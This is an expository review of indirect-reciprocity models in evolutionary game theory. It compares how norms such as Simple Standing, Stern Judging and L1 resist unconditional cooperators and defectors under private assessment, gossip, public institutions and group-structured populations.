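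The calculated payoffs of Simple Standing and ALLC are equal when 21.45% of people follow Simple Standing, and ALLD begins to earn more than ALLC if that share falls below 21.37%. In a population of 1,000, the difference between these shares is less than one person. Selection also does little to correct a fall. At 15%, followers of Simple Standing earn only 0.007 more than ALLC players, while a defector entering the population would earn 0.3 more than either. Even when followers of Simple Standing are very rare, they earn only 0.02 more than ALLC players, which they save by refusing to help the 2% of people with bad reputations.

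Luck easily outweighs differences of this size. Okada and colleagues counted payoffs over the last 10,000 games of each generation, in which each of the 100 players would be the recipient 100 times on average. The actual number would typically vary by about 10, which is worth 0.3 points at b = 3. Players who copy a high earner are therefore often copying someone who was just lucky.

So in a small population, the likely sequence is that ALLC spreads through Simple Standing until the two roughly balance, the number of norm followers drifts down, and a defector arrives while it is low. Nowak and Sigmund's simulated populations collapsed in much the same way, although there ALLC had entered by drift from the start. A small number of defectors helps the norm followers somewhat, because refusing defectors saves money and rarely looks unjustified. Whether this is enough depends on how far the number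 of norm followers has already fallen.

### Measuring how long cooperation lasts

If every norm can be invaded, it makes more sense to ask how much of the time a population cooperates than whether it has reached an ESS. The usual method assumes a finite population. Like Murase and Hilbe's proof, it also assumes that mutations are so rare that each mutant strategy either spreads to the whole population (fixation) or disappears before the next one arrives.

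The chance of fixation depends on how people copy each other. Under the rule in Okada and colleagues' simulations, a player who earns π₁ and compares themselves with someone who earns π₂ copies that person with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π₂ − π₁))).

The parameter β measures how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. When it is zero they copy at random. Let d(j) be the mutants' payoff minus the residents' payoff when there are j mutants. If players update one at a time, the population is e^(−βd(j)) times as likely to lose a mutant at the next change as to gain one. Multiplying these ratios along the path from one mutant to N gives the fixation probability:

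ρ = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−β(d(1) + d(2) + … + d(k)))], with the sum running over k from 1 to N − 1.

A mutant that always earns the same as the residents has d(j) = 0, so every term in the sum is 1 and ρ = 1/N. In a population of 100, one such mutant in a hundred takes over. With β = 1, a mutant that always earns 0.1 less than the residents takes over about once in 200,000 attempts. One that always earns 0.004 less takes over about once in 123, almost as often as a neutral mutant. In an infinite population, a disadvantage of 0.004 would be enough for the residents to resist the mutant, but in a population of 100 it protects them very little.

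The random helpers who match the residents' average rate of helping are neutral mutants of this kind. Under solitary observation, they replace a population of 100 conditional cooperators in about 1% of attempts.

Fixation probabilities also determine how long each strategy lasts. If the next mutant has a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking over, the resident strategy will last for about 3,000 mutants on average. A population that alternates between a cooperative norm that lasts for 3,000 mutants and ALLD, which lasts for 1,000, would cooperate 75% of the time, even though ALLD is an ESS and the cooperative norm is not. Evolutionary stability makes it hard for a mutant to replace ALLD in a finite population, but not impossible. Conversely, a norm can be an ESS and still be so hard to reach that the population rarely adopts it.

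Schmid and colleagues measured these shares of time for first-order norms in a population of 50 with b/c = 5. Each norm specified the probabilities of thinking well of a stranger, of approving of someone who had helped and of approving of someone who had refused. Mutants drew all three at random, and everyone saw every game. The population spent 63.5% of the time close to conditional cooperation when any two players could expect only a few games together, and 75.3% when the games went on indefinitely. It spent nearly all the remaining time close to ALLD. Generous Scoring is the only fully cooperative equilibrium among these norms, so cooperation prevailed most of the time without a cooperative ESS.

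Most of the mutants that displaced defectors were conditional cooperators who approved of help much more often than of refusals. These players do badly while they are rare because they can give one another good reputations only after meeting often enough. Their payoffs rise faster than in proportion to their numbers. Schmid and colleagues infer that cooperation through reputation needs conditions in which one strategy can form a large majority. Cooperation fell sharply when they raised the mutation rate above about one per generation, because cooperative populations became easier to invade and defecting ones harder. Cooperation based on direct experience declined much less.

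These percentages are therefore comparable only between models that make similar assumptions about population size, the strength of selection and which mutants appear. The assumption of rare mutations also fits poorly for a mixture such as Simple Standing and ALLC. In a large population the two can coexist for so long that the next mutant will probably arrive before the population returns to a single strategy. Okada and colleagues simulate all the strategies together, with mutations occurring throughout, which suits that case better.

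## How much agreement between observers makes a norm stable?

A mixture of norm followers and ALLC players can keep defectors out, but by such a small margin that chance can let them in. For a single norm to be an ESS in the strict sense, people's opinions have to be correlated, so that Alice's opinion of Bob helps her predict Charlie's. Murase and Hilbe calculated how much correlation a norm needs. Their conditions are the same whether opinions match because people watched the same act, gossiped or heard the same announcement.

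### What Alice's opinion tells her about Charlie's

Let h again be the chance that a randomly chosen person regards Bob as good. Let h_G be the chance that Charlie regards Bob as good if Alice does, and h_B the chance that Charlie regards Bob as good if Alice regards him as bad. Alice and Charlie are interchangeable, so it is as common for only Alice to approve of Bob as for only Charlie to do so. Therefore

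h(1 − h_G) = (1 − h)h_B.

The difference h_G − h_B is the correlation coefficient between two people's opinions. It is 0 if opinions are independent, because h_G and h_B both equal h, and 1 under public assessment, where h_G is 1 and h_B is 0.

Two people can agree often even when their opinions are uncorrelated. Under Simple Standing with solitary observation and an error rate of 0.02, Alice and Charlie agree about Bob 78% of the time, but only because each thinks well of nearly everybody.

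### When it pays to refuse

Suppose Alice is a mutant who judges people as the residents do but may act differently on her opinions. If Charlie regards Bob as good, helping Bob raises the chance that Charlie will later help Alice by

Δ_G = [R̃(good, help) − R̃(good, refuse)] × [P(good) − P(bad)].

Δ_B is the corresponding change if Charlie regards Bob as bad, and it can be negative.

If Alice regards Bob as good, Charlie agrees with probability h_G, so her average gain from helping Bob is

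b[h_G Δ_G + (1 − h_G)Δ_B] − c.

If she regards Bob as bad, her average gain from helping him is

b[h_B Δ_G + (1 − h_B)Δ_B] − c.

Murase and Hilbe weight these gains by how often each case arises. Multiplying the gain for a good recipient by h gives α_G, and multiplying the gain for a bad one by 1 − h gives α_B. If Alice helps good recipients with probability P′(good) and bad ones with probability P′(bad), her payoff is

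α_G P′(good) + α_B P′(bad) + a constant.

Alice should therefore help people she regards as good if α_G is positive, and people she regards as bad if α_B is positive. Conditional cooperation is her only best action rule when α_G > 0 and α_B < 0. If opinions are independent, h_G equals h_B and the two gains are equal, so α_G and α_B have the same sign and she does best with ALLC or ALLD. Under public assessment, the conditions reduce to those of Glynatsi and colleagues, and she only has to compare bΔ_G and bΔ_B with c.

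In between, the gain from helping a good recipient exceeds the gain from helping a bad one by

b(h_G − h_B)(Δ_G − Δ_B).

For a norm to be stable, observers' opinions must be correlated, and the norm must reward help to good recipients more than help to bad ones. Image Scoring rewards both equally, so no amount of agreement can stabilize it. The cost c of helping must also be low enough that helping good recipients is worthwhile, and high enough that helping bad ones is not.

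Under Simple Standing, Δ_G is 1 − 2μ and Δ_B is zero, so the conditions become

(1 − 2μ)h_B < c/b < (1 − 2μ)h_G.

ALLC can invade if the left-hand inequality fails, and ALLD can invade if the right-hand one fails. With b/c = 5 and an error rate of 0.02, h_B has to be below 0.21, so when Alice regards somebody as bad, about four in five observers have to agree with her.

Stern Judging also penalizes help to bad recipients, so Δ_B is −(1 − 2μ). Murase and Hilbe show that α_B is then always negative, which means that ALLC can never invade. To keep out ALLD, the norm needs

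(2h_G − 1)(1 − 2μ) > c/b.

In the same example, h_G has to be above 0.604.

### Simple Standing when everybody watches

Simultaneous observation, in which everybody sees every act, is one way to correlate opinions. People still judge one another separately, but they do so on the same evidence. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki developed a method for this case in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022), and Murase and Hilbe build on it. The method tracks each person's "goodness", the share of the population that thinks well of them.

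Suppose everyone follows Simple Standing and observers seldom make errors. Most people have just helped somebody, so their goodness is 1 − μ, and the few bad opinions of them are isolated mistakes. If Alice mistakenly regards Bob as bad, she refuses to help him, and nearly everyone condemns her because they still regard Bob as good. At any time, a fraction of about μ of the population is in Alice's position, with a goodness close to zero. When somebody refuses to help Alice, most observers approve, so the condemnation does not spread much further.

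Isolated mistakes and widely shared condemnations therefore contribute about equally to the total of bad opinions. If Alice regards somebody as bad, there is about an even chance that nearly everyone agrees with her or that she is almost alone. So h_B is about one half, while h_G is about 1 − μ. With these values, the conditions for Simple Standing to be stable are met when b/c is between about 1 and 2. Murase and Hilbe note that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the same range against ALLC and ALLD in a 2024 paper.

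A high b/c lets ALLC invade because it increases the loss from a mistaken refusal. When Alice refuses someone she regards as bad, she saves c, but about half the time the observers regard that person as good, and she then loses help worth b. If b is more than twice c, she does better to help. In the running example, with b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 0.02, the refusal saves 1 point and loses about 2.5 on average. The residents earn 3.84 and a lone ALLC mutant earns 3.90. With solitary observation, the residents earned 3.50 and the mutant 3.90. Shared observation nearly closes this gap, but it doesn't make Simple Standing an ESS at this b/c.

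### Mutants who judge differently

Murase and Hilbe consider mutants who share the residents' assessment rule but not their action rule. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) instead makes every player a conditional cooperator and lets mutants use any of the 16 second-order assessment rules that give a definite verdict in each case. Everybody observes every act and judges it independently.

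Only three of the 16 rules could be evolutionarily stable. One regards everyone as bad, and is stable for any b/c because its followers help nobody except by mistake. Shunning is stable in a narrow range of b/c, and Simple Standing in a much wider one. Followers of Image Scoring invade Simple Standing when b/c is too low, and mutants who regard everyone as good invade it when b/c is too high. At an error rate of 0.1, Simple Standing was stable at b/c = 3 but not at 1.1 or 20.

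The result at b/c = 3 seems to conflict with the upper limit of about 2, but the two analyses consider different invaders. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, a mutant who regards everyone as good still makes assessment errors, so with an error rate of 0.1 it refuses one recipient in ten at random. Most of those recipients have good reputations, and refusing them harms the mutant's own. An ALLC player in Murase and Hilbe's analysis never refuses anyone. With an error rate of 0.02 and a very large population, the upper limit on b/c is about 2 against ALLC and about 14 against the mutant who makes errors. At b/c = 5, Simple Standing is therefore stable against the error-making mutant but not against ALLC, even though the two act alike in 98% of games.

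### Why Stern Judging fails with the same evidence

Under Stern Judging, people's opinions can become uncorrelated even when everyone watches every act. Suppose 98% of people think well of Bob and Alice helps him. The 98% approve of her and the other 2% disapprove, apart from a few errors on each side, so 96.1% think well of her. If somebody then helps Alice, 94.2% think well of that donor.

At an error rate of 0.02, the donor's goodness is always 4% closer to one half than the recipient's was. If the donor refuses, the majority may switch sides, but the gap from one half still shrinks by 4%. Disagreements about the recipient carry over to the donor and every judgement adds new errors, so eventually half the population thinks well of each person and half thinks badly. Then h and h_G are both one half, the correlation is zero, and ALLD can invade at any b/c.

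Disagreement doesn't spread this way under Simple Standing, because observers approve of anyone they see help, whatever they think of the recipient. Each act of help therefore brings the donor's goodness back to 98%. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki conclude that a norm must be moderately simple to survive private assessment. They found that three other assessment rules lead to the same even split as Stern Judging.

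Murase and Hilbe also simulated norms in which an observer approves of help to a bad recipient with a probability between 0 (Stern Judging) and 1 (Simple Standing). At a probability of about one half, people helped in around 90% of games and the norm was stable over a wide range of b/c. As the probability rose towards 1, the range narrowed because ALLC could invade more easily. When they held the probability at one half and reduced the number of observers per act, the range also narrowed, and it disappeared as the number approached one.

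### How much gossip it takes

People who did not watch the same act can still reach the same opinion by talking. Murase and Hilbe apply their conditions to a gossip model by Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin (2024). In each round, every person first forms a new opinion of each of the others, as in solitary observation. They then gossip in many small steps. In each step, a randomly chosen person asks another for an opinion of a third and adopts it.

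Nobody in the model lies, and good and bad opinions are equally easy to pass on, so gossip doesn't directly change the average opinion. It does replace some people's opinions with copies of others', and so creates agreement. If τ measures how long the gossip lasts, the chance that two people's opinions of Bob still come from different observers is e^(−τ). This gives

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ),

and the correlation between opinions is 1 − e^(−τ). With no gossip opinions are independent, and with unlimited gossip the model becomes public assessment.

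Agreement then raises h indirectly, because more refusals look justified to observers. The table shows results for an error rate of 0.02, calculated from Murase and Hilbe's equations. "Help" is the share of games in which donors help when everyone follows the norm, and "stable for" gives the values of b/c at which no mutant with a different action rule can invade.

| Gossip duration τ | Correlation of opinions | Simple Standing: help | Simple Standing: stable for | Stern Judging: help | Stern Judging: stable for |
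|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (solitary observation) | 0 | 87.5% | none | 50% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 90.6% | 1.14 to 1.27 | 55.0% | above 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 94.0% | 1.09 to 1.50 | 66.2% | above 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 97.0% | 1.05 to 2.9 | 94.0% | above 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 97.9% | 1.04 to 21 | 97.8% | above 1.04 |
| Unlimited (public assessment) | 1 | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | above 1.04 |

Kawakatsu and colleagues asked how much gossip Stern Judging needs to resist ALLC and ALLD. If b/c is above 1/(1 − 2μ), the threshold is

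τ* = ln{ [2 − b/(b − c/(2(1 − μ)))] × b/(b − c/(1 − 2μ)) }.

Murase and Hilbe derive the same threshold from α_G and show that it holds against every other action rule, including those with random choices. For b/c = 5 and an error rate of 0.02, τ* is about 0.11, and the correlation between opinions at that point is also only about 0.11.

A norm can be stable at this threshold without producing much cooperation. Donors help in only 56% of games, and followers of Stern Judging earn 2.23, compared with 3.92 under public assessment. Defectors can't invade because they earn slightly less than the followers do. More gossip raises cooperation quickly, to 94% at τ = 1.

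Followers of Simple Standing, a more lenient norm than Stern Judging, help 87.5% of the time without any gossip. But at b/c = 5 the norm becomes stable only when τ exceeds about 1.54, roughly fourteen times the threshold for Stern Judging. Below 1.54, Alice can't be confident enough that others share her bad opinions, so she does better by helping everyone. Stern Judging is stable with little agreement, but its followers need a lot of agreement to cooperate often.

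A τ of 0.11 also involves more gossip than it may seem to. The model has τN³/2 acts of gossip per round, spread over about N² opinions, so people replace each of their opinions τN/2 times on average before they next judge for themselves. For Stern Judging to be stable at b/c = 5 in a population of 100, they have to replace each opinion between five and six times. For Simple Standing, they have to do so about 77 times. Both numbers are ten times larger in a population of 1,000, because one conversation makes only two people agree and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people.

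Opinions align more easily in small populations, so Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of keeping them aligned may limit the size of human groups that rely on reputation. They connect this with Dunbar's number, an estimate of typical human group size, though their model doesn't predict any particular limit.

### Judging the recipient as well as the donor

People may also be able to align their opinions without talking, by judging recipients as well as donors. In the study by Tham and colleagues that Kobe University reported, one rule, called "recipient image scoring", worked particularly well. Under this rule, an observer regards a person who receives help as good and a person who is refused help as bad.

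Conditional cooperators help only people they regard as good. If Alice is one, an observer who judges Bob by how she treats him adopts her opinion of him, as if she had shared it through gossip. Tham and colleagues found that judging people this way keeps disagreements from spreading.

Using the supercomputer Fugaku, they found 61 stable and highly cooperative norms. All of them include some re-judging of recipients, though not necessarily recipient image scoring. Tham infers that judging the recipient may contribute to stable cooperation more generally than researchers had recognized. Murase and Hilbe had studied such double updates in 2023 with public information, but observers in that setting already agree, so the updates could not have this aligning effect.

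Murase and Hilbe proved that re-judging recipients doesn't help when opinions are independent. The gossip model shows why this is consistent with the 61 stable norms. If Charlie is the only observer when Alice helps Bob, only he copies her opinion of Bob, and the next time he sees Bob receive a decision, the donor will almost certainly be someone else. Each person also copies only about one opinion for every judgement of their own, whereas Stern Judging at b/c = 5 needs five or six copies per judgement in a population of 100, and more in a larger one. So in a large population where each interaction has only one observer, opinions stay almost independent and the proof still applies.

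If many people watch Alice help Bob, they all adopt her opinion of him at once, even if they had disagreed about him before. So recipient image scoring can create strong correlation between observers' opinions, but in a large population it does so only if many people see the same act.

It also spreads mistakes. If Alice wrongly regards Bob as bad and refuses to cooperate with him in front of a crowd, the crowd will think badly of him although he has done nothing. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says researchers still have to find out whether people form opinions this way.

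### Announcements and second looks

A public institution can align opinions by judging people and publishing its verdicts. If everyone accepts the verdicts, the result is public assessment. To see how much acceptance a norm needs, suppose people judge one another as in solitary observation, and an institution then publishes one randomly chosen observer's opinion of each person. Everyone else adopts each published opinion with probability s. Two people both adopt it with probability s², so the correlation between their opinions is about s².

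With b/c = 5 and an error rate of 0.02, Stern Judging is then stable if s is above about 0.33, and Simple Standing if s is above about 0.89. These thresholds don't depend on population size, because one announcement can reach any number of people, whereas gossip creates agreement between only two people at a time. An institution that reaches only some people, or a group that shares opinions only among its own members, creates agreement in parts of the image matrix and leaves disagreement in the rest.

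Murase and Hilbe see the same logic in earlier work on punishing people who break norms. In a model by Dalkiran and colleagues, group members can punish an offence only if it is close to common knowledge, meaning that they are confident it happened, confident that others are confident, and so on. If they disagree about whether it happened, anyone who punishes alone loses too much.

In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) studied people who have so much information that they need neither gossip nor institutions. Each observer looks at several of a person's acts before forming an opinion, and tolerates some bad ones. The researchers found that this approach, which they sum up as "look twice, forgive once", can produce agreement and maintain cooperation.

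Observers can agree in this way without their opinions being correlated in the sense that matters for an ESS. Looking at more acts helps them tell defectors from cooperators, so their opinions are correlated when the population contains both. But if everybody follows the same norm and each observer looks at different acts, Alice still can't use her bad opinion of Bob to predict Charlie's. A mutant who helps at random, as often as the residents do, would still look like a resident. Looking at more acts can therefore make cooperation more common and more robust without making any one norm strictly stable.

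### Who pays for agreement?

Murase and Hilbe don't claim that correlated opinions are enough for evolutionary stability. Their α_G and α_B test only mutants that act differently. A mutant that judges differently might invade if its assessment rule brought its opinions closer to other people's. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested different assessment rules for simultaneous observation but kept the action rule fixed. A norm that passes both tests could still fail against a mutant that both acts and judges differently.

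Aligning opinions may also take time for gossip or money to fund an institution. Murase and Hilbe leave open how such mechanisms evolve alongside norms, but their equations can be used to calculate how much Alice would gain from knowing what others think. Suppose observation is solitary, with b = 5, c = 1 and an error rate of 0.02. Among followers of Simple Standing, always knowing the observer's opinion of the recipient is worth only 0.125 points to her per game as donor, the difference between 4.025 and the 3.90 that ALLC earns. Among followers of Stern Judging, she earns 2.50 by never helping and 4.40 if she knows the observer's opinion, so knowing it is worth up to 1.9 points per game. People therefore have much more reason to seek out others' opinions under Stern Judging, which also needs less gossip to become stable.

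## Can cooperation last when people learn mostly within their own group?

A norm's stability doesn't determine how often people will follow it. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) used a supercomputer to simulate competition among all second-order and third-order norms and find which ones a population would follow over a long period. Cooperation was rare in a single well-mixed population, but almost complete in a population split into groups whose members mostly imitated one another, provided that people could adopt third-order norms.

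In their main simulations, everyone saw every act and judged it separately. Opinions were therefore private but partly shared, unlike the independent opinions in Murase and Hilbe's proof.

### Two thousand norms in competition

Many of the 4,096 possible third-order norms are duplicates, because "good" and "bad" are only labels and swapping them throughout a norm gives the same norm under another description. Sixty-four norms are unchanged by the swap and the other 4,032 form pairs, which leaves 2,080 distinct norms. The same reasoning gives 36 distinct second-order norms. Of the 2,080 distinct third-order norms, 136 are forms of ALLD, because a player who never helps acts the same way whatever their assessment rule. Another 136 are forms of ALLC. The 36 second-order norms include 10 of each.

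The well-mixed population had 50 players. Murase and Hilbe assumed that mutations are rare and calculated how likely each norm is to replace every other norm. This calculation requires the payoffs of both norms at every stage of a takeover, from one mutant to 49. No formula gives these payoffs when people judge the same acts separately, so Murase and Hilbe estimated them by simulation. With about 2.2 million pairs of norms, 49 stages and five runs per stage, they needed about 550 million simulations, each of a million donation games.

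Earlier studies had mostly tested one norm at a time against ALLC and ALLD. Murase and Hilbe began with the same kind of contest and measured how often each norm's followers help one another and how much of the time the population follows the norm. Because observers make mistakes, a norm has to be forgiving to score well on the first measure, but it also has to be strict enough to keep out ALLC and ALLD to score well on the second. No second-order norm scored well on both. Stern Judging scored poorly on both, while followers of Simple Standing often helped one another but the population rarely followed it. Among the third-order norms, L1, L2 and L7 (Staying), all members of the leading eight, scored well on both.

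### Why Simple Standing rarely gets started

Simple Standing does poorly even though Fujimoto and Ohtsuki had found it to be evolutionarily stable over a wide range of b/c. An ESS analysis starts with a population that already follows the norm, so it doesn't test whether a few followers can spread among defectors. Murase and Hilbe found that their chance of doing so is close to zero.

The trouble comes from the way defectors treat one another. Suppose Charlie is the only follower of Simple Standing in a population of defectors. When Dana refuses to help Bob, whom Charlie regards as bad, Charlie considers the refusal justified and regards Dana as good. He then helps Dana when he has the chance, although she has never helped anybody. Let g be the share of defectors whom Charlie regards as good. In the long run,

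g = (1 − μ)(1 − g) + μg,

and the solution is one half at any error rate. Charlie therefore helps half of the defectors he meets, which costs him half a point per game as donor when c = 1, and nobody helps him in return.

L1 differs from Simple Standing mainly in how it treats a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Simple Standing restores that donor's good name, but under L1 the donor stays bad. A defector can then become good in Charlie's eyes only when he makes a mistake. The equation becomes

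g = μ(1 − g) + g[(1 − μ)(1 − g) + μg],

so Charlie regards one defector in eight as good if the error rate is 0.02. He also helps everyone on the rare occasions when he regards himself as bad. In all he helps about 14% of recipients, compared with 50% under Simple Standing, and so needs fewer like-minded players around him before his norm pays.

The difference persists as the norm spreads. When half the population are defectors, a rough calculation with b = 5 and the same error rate suggests that followers of Simple Standing regard more than a third of the defectors as good, compared with about 4% for followers of L1. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations of this contest, defectors earned a moderate payoff among followers of Simple Standing and close to the minimum among followers of L1.

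L1 also copes well with disagreement, as Simple Standing does, because its followers approve of help whatever they think of the recipient.

### How a well-mixed population loses cooperation

L1 does well when its only competitors are ALLC and ALLD, but not when it competes with every other norm. With all 36 second-order norms in play, Murase and Hilbe found almost no cooperation at any error rate they tried. With all 2,080 third-order norms, people helped in fewer than 20% of games on average. Several cooperative norms, including L1 to L5 and L7, were among the most common individual norms, but people used ALLD or another uncooperative norm most of the time.

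The population moves through a cycle. L1, L2 or L7 displaces ALLD, and people start to cooperate. ALLC then replaces that norm, either directly or after another norm has replaced it. L1 and ALLC players earn almost the same because nearly everybody has a good reputation, so L1 players rarely refuse to help. ALLC therefore spreads mostly by chance. Once everyone helps unconditionally, a defector takes over easily and the cycle starts again.

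The probability of each step explains why the population spends so little of this cycle cooperating. About one mutant in 15 is a form of ALLC. If it is neutral, it takes over a population of 50 once in 50 attempts, so a population following L1 will turn into ALLC after about 750 mutants on average, if nothing else replaces L1 first. ALLD mutants are about as common, but with b = 5, c = 1 and Murase and Hilbe's strength of selection, they take over from ALLC two times in three. ALLD therefore replaces ALLC after only about 23 mutants on average, and other uncooperative norms shorten ALLC's life further. Cooperation can then return only after one of the few norms that can displace ALLD arises and takes over, and only one mutant in 2,080 is L1.

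Norms stricter than L1 towards helpers don't solve the problem. Under L2, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. This makes it hard for ALLC to invade, but it also makes disagreements more damaging. L1, L3, L4 and L7, which let such a donor stay good, earn more than L2 and can replace it. ALLC can then drift in. Simple Standing can't displace ALLD, but it still appears in the full contest because it can replace L2 or drift into a population that follows L1 or L7.

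Murase and Hilbe's results thus depend partly on which rivals they allowed. Limiting the contest to L1, ALLC and ALLD excludes the norms through which cooperation breaks down and makes the next mutant much more likely to be L1.

### Splitting the population into groups

Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. People play only with members of their own group, and only those members see and judge their acts. Someone who reconsiders their norm usually looks at another member of their group, and is more likely to copy that member's norm if that member earns more. Occasionally they look at a member of a different group instead, or try a norm at random. Christoph Hauert and Lorens Imhof had introduced this arrangement for simpler games.

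Because imitation within groups is so much more frequent, a new norm spreads through its group or disappears before another arrives. Each group is therefore nearly always uniform, although different groups can follow different norms. That makes it possible to describe the whole population by the share of groups that follow each norm. If x_p is the share following norm p, then with a very large number of groups

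rate of change of x_p = (1 − r) Σ x_p x_q φ(q→p) + (r/K) Σ [x_q ρ(q→p) − x_p ρ(p→q)].

Both sums run over all the other norms q. K is the number of norms, and ρ(q→p) is the probability that a single follower of p takes over a group that follows q. The number r is the share of new arrivals that come from mutation instead of comparison with another group. Murase and Hilbe set it to 0.05.

The first sum describes copying between groups. A person in a group that follows q has to meet someone from a group that follows p, which is why the two shares are multiplied. The person then has to copy the outsider, and the copied norm has to take over the person's own group. Subtracting the same process in the opposite direction gives

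φ(q→p) = f(q→p)ρ(q→p) − f(p→q)ρ(p→q),

where f(q→p) is the chance that a follower of q copies a follower of p after comparing payoffs. The second sum does the same for mutations. A mutant doesn't need a model to copy, so the share of groups that already follow its norm makes no difference to how often it appears.

ALLC and ALLD show that the two stages can favor different strategies. With b = 5 and c = 1, people in an ALLC group earn 4 and people in an ALLD group earn nothing. A defector who compares earnings with an outside cooperator therefore copies them 98% of the time. But the new cooperator is alone among 49 defectors, earns less than they do, and almost never converts them. A cooperator who meets an outside defector copies them only about 2% of the time, because the defector earns so little, but the new defector then takes over the group two times in three. On balance, ALLD gains groups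 from ALLC at a rate of about 0.012 per meeting, even though people in ALLD groups earn much less.

Prosperous groups therefore have an advantage only if their norm can also take over a group of defectors. L1 can, since a lone follower of L1 is more likely to take over an ALLD group than a neutral mutant would be. L1 groups also earn nearly as much as ALLC groups, so defectors are almost as likely to copy them.

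### What the groups change

With second-order norms, Murase and Hilbe found more cooperation in groups than in a well-mixed population, but people usually still helped in fewer than half of games. Most groups followed ALLD, and a minority followed one of the leading eight. Groups that follow Simple Standing prosper, and defectors in other groups readily copy their members, but the copied norm hardly ever spreads through the copier's own group.

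With third-order norms, nearly everybody cooperated over a wide range of benefits and error rates. All norms started out equally common. In a typical run with b = 3 and an error rate of 0.02, ALLD dominated at first. More and more groups then adopted either L1 or a variant in which bad donors refuse bad recipients instead of helping them. Later, Simple Standing and L7 sometimes spread too. These norms earn almost the same payoffs, so the competition among them was much slower than the decline of ALLD. L2 stayed rare because norms like L1 could displace it. Cooperation did not always increase with b, especially when errors were frequent, and Murase and Hilbe could not trace this to any one norm.

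Even when the population is divided, an L1 group can drift to ALLC as easily as a well-mixed population can. But other groups still follow L1, and some follow ALLD. Any defectors in neighbouring groups soon take over the ALLC group, and a follower of L1 can later convert the resulting ALLD group. The collapse is therefore confined to one group at a time, whereas it would have ended cooperation throughout a well-mixed population.

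The surviving ALLD groups limit the spread of ALLC. Because L1 and ALLC earn almost the same, they replace each other at nearly equal rates, and with a very large number of groups most of this drift cancels out. Which of them becomes common then depends on how they compete with ALLD, and L1 gains groups from ALLD while ALLC loses groups to it. Mutation has a similar effect because a new defector takes over an ALLC group two times in three but almost never takes over an L1 group. Murase and Hilbe found that ALLD never disappeared. If it had, only further mutations would have stopped ALLC from spreading.

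When people learn mostly within their own group, cooperation can last only if there are many groups. With only a few, they might all drift to ALLC at about the same time, or ALLD might die out and return only when hardly anyone was left to resist it. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations with a limited number of groups, the population changed from uncooperative to cooperative as they added more groups. The results were similar with other group sizes and error rates.

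However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing a population. Each group in the main simulations was as large as the entire well-mixed population, so the divided population was far larger in total. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) had used the same kind of groups to study repeated games between the same two people, but compared populations of equal total size. Groups increased cooperation when b was small, but well-mixed populations cooperated more when b was large. Splitting a population means each person competes with fewer others, and strategies that aim to earn more than a partner do well in small populations. The same disadvantage could apply to reputation, so these results don't show that breaking up an existing community makes it more cooperative.

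### Groups with a single observer per act

The group results are consistent with Murase and Hilbe's proof about independent opinions. The main simulations set q, the probability that a group member sees a given act, to 1. Murase and Hilbe report that the results stay qualitatively the same as q varies, but their main text gives neither the range of q nor a separate result for acts with a single observer. In a group of 50, an act has about one observer on average when q is close to 0.02. The main results don't show whether groups can support nearly full cooperation in that case.

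Some of the mechanism would carry over. A lone L1 follower among defectors judges them by the acts he sees himself, whether or not anyone else is watching. He would still help only about 14% of them, so L1 would keep its early advantage over Simple Standing when invading ALLD.

But ALLC would be much harder to keep out. In the running example, the first ALLC mutant among followers of Simple Standing earns 3.9 to their 3.5 under solitary observation. In a group of 50, this mutant has more than a one-in-five chance of taking over, compared with one in 50 for a neutral mutant, according to calculations that use Murase and Hilbe's equations and the strength of selection from their group study. The drift between the two strategies no longer cancels out, and ALLC gains many more groups from Simple Standing than it loses to Simple Standing.

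L1 faces a similar problem because its followers also refuse people whom others regard as good. The remaining ALLD groups would have to offset a strong, steady flow towards ALLC, whereas in the main simulations they only had to break a near-tie. Cooperation could still persist in some groups while collapsing in others. How much would remain depends on how often each norm replaces the others, which the proof doesn't show. Murase and Hilbe suggested group structure as a possible remedy for independent opinions, but their main simulations support it only for opinions that people form by watching the same acts.

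### When whole tribes compete

An older study also placed norms in competing groups, but a different norm won. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. All members of a tribe shared one assessment rule, which was one of 256 possible rules of up to third order. Individuals could choose only their action rule, from 16 possibilities. In each generation, everyone played once with every other member of their tribe, and people with higher payoffs passed on their action rules more often.

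Tribes also occasionally came into conflict. In the simplest version, the tribe with the higher average payoff won. The loser's assessment rule then shifted towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few of the winner's members replaced members of the losing tribe. Pacheco and colleagues tried several other forms of conflict, including a war of attrition in which richer tribes tend to hold out longer. They ran 500 simulations for each value of b, letting each settle for 9,000 generations before recording the next 1,000. Stern Judging emerged for the different values of b under each form of conflict.

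Reputations in this model are public. Only one person sees each act, as under solitary observation, but that person's verdict reaches the whole tribe without distortion, so everyone ends up with the same opinion. As in the gossip model, Stern Judging depends on how far people agree afterwards, not on how many saw the act.

Pacheco and colleagues attribute Stern Judging's success to its clarity. In every encounter one action earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, and a donor can always regain a good reputation with a single act. The norm's treatment of ALLC probably helps too. When reputations are public, a lone ALLC player falls further behind followers of Stern Judging than behind followers of Simple Standing, so selection within a tribe is better at preventing the slow drift to ALLC that ends cooperation in Murase and Hilbe's well-mixed population.

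These advantages disappear when people's opinions are independent. In the model of *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), a population of defectors is then the only stable outcome under Stern Judging. In Murase and Hilbe's model of gossip, followers of Stern Judging help in 94% of games when the correlation between opinions is 0.63, so their earlier claim that the norm generally succeeds only when opinions match perfectly looks too strong. But having everyone watch the same act doesn't produce such a correlation under Stern Judging, which is why the norm fails in their groups.

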